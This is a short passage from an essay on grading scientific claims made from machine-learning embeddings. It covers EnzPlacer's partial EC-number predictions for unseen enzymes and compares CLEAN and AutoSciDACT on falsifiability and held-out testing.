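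When an enzyme's exact function is missing from the training data, EnzPlacer, the method in *How not to be seen* (Ma, Joshi and colleagues, 2026), predicts only the first three parts of the EC number. For a reaction such as 3.13.1.8, it would aim for 3.13.1. Ma and colleagues offer these predictions as falsifiable hypotheses for experimenters, which puts them in the middle grade.

CLEAN and AutoSciDACT are stronger cases than the finch map or the clusters of children because both use a stated rule to turn positions in the embedding space into a claim that could prove false. Both also test that claim on data not used in training, such as newly catalogued enzymes or a withheld kind of jet. But only the enzyme experiments settled a question that was in dispute when the model made its prediction.
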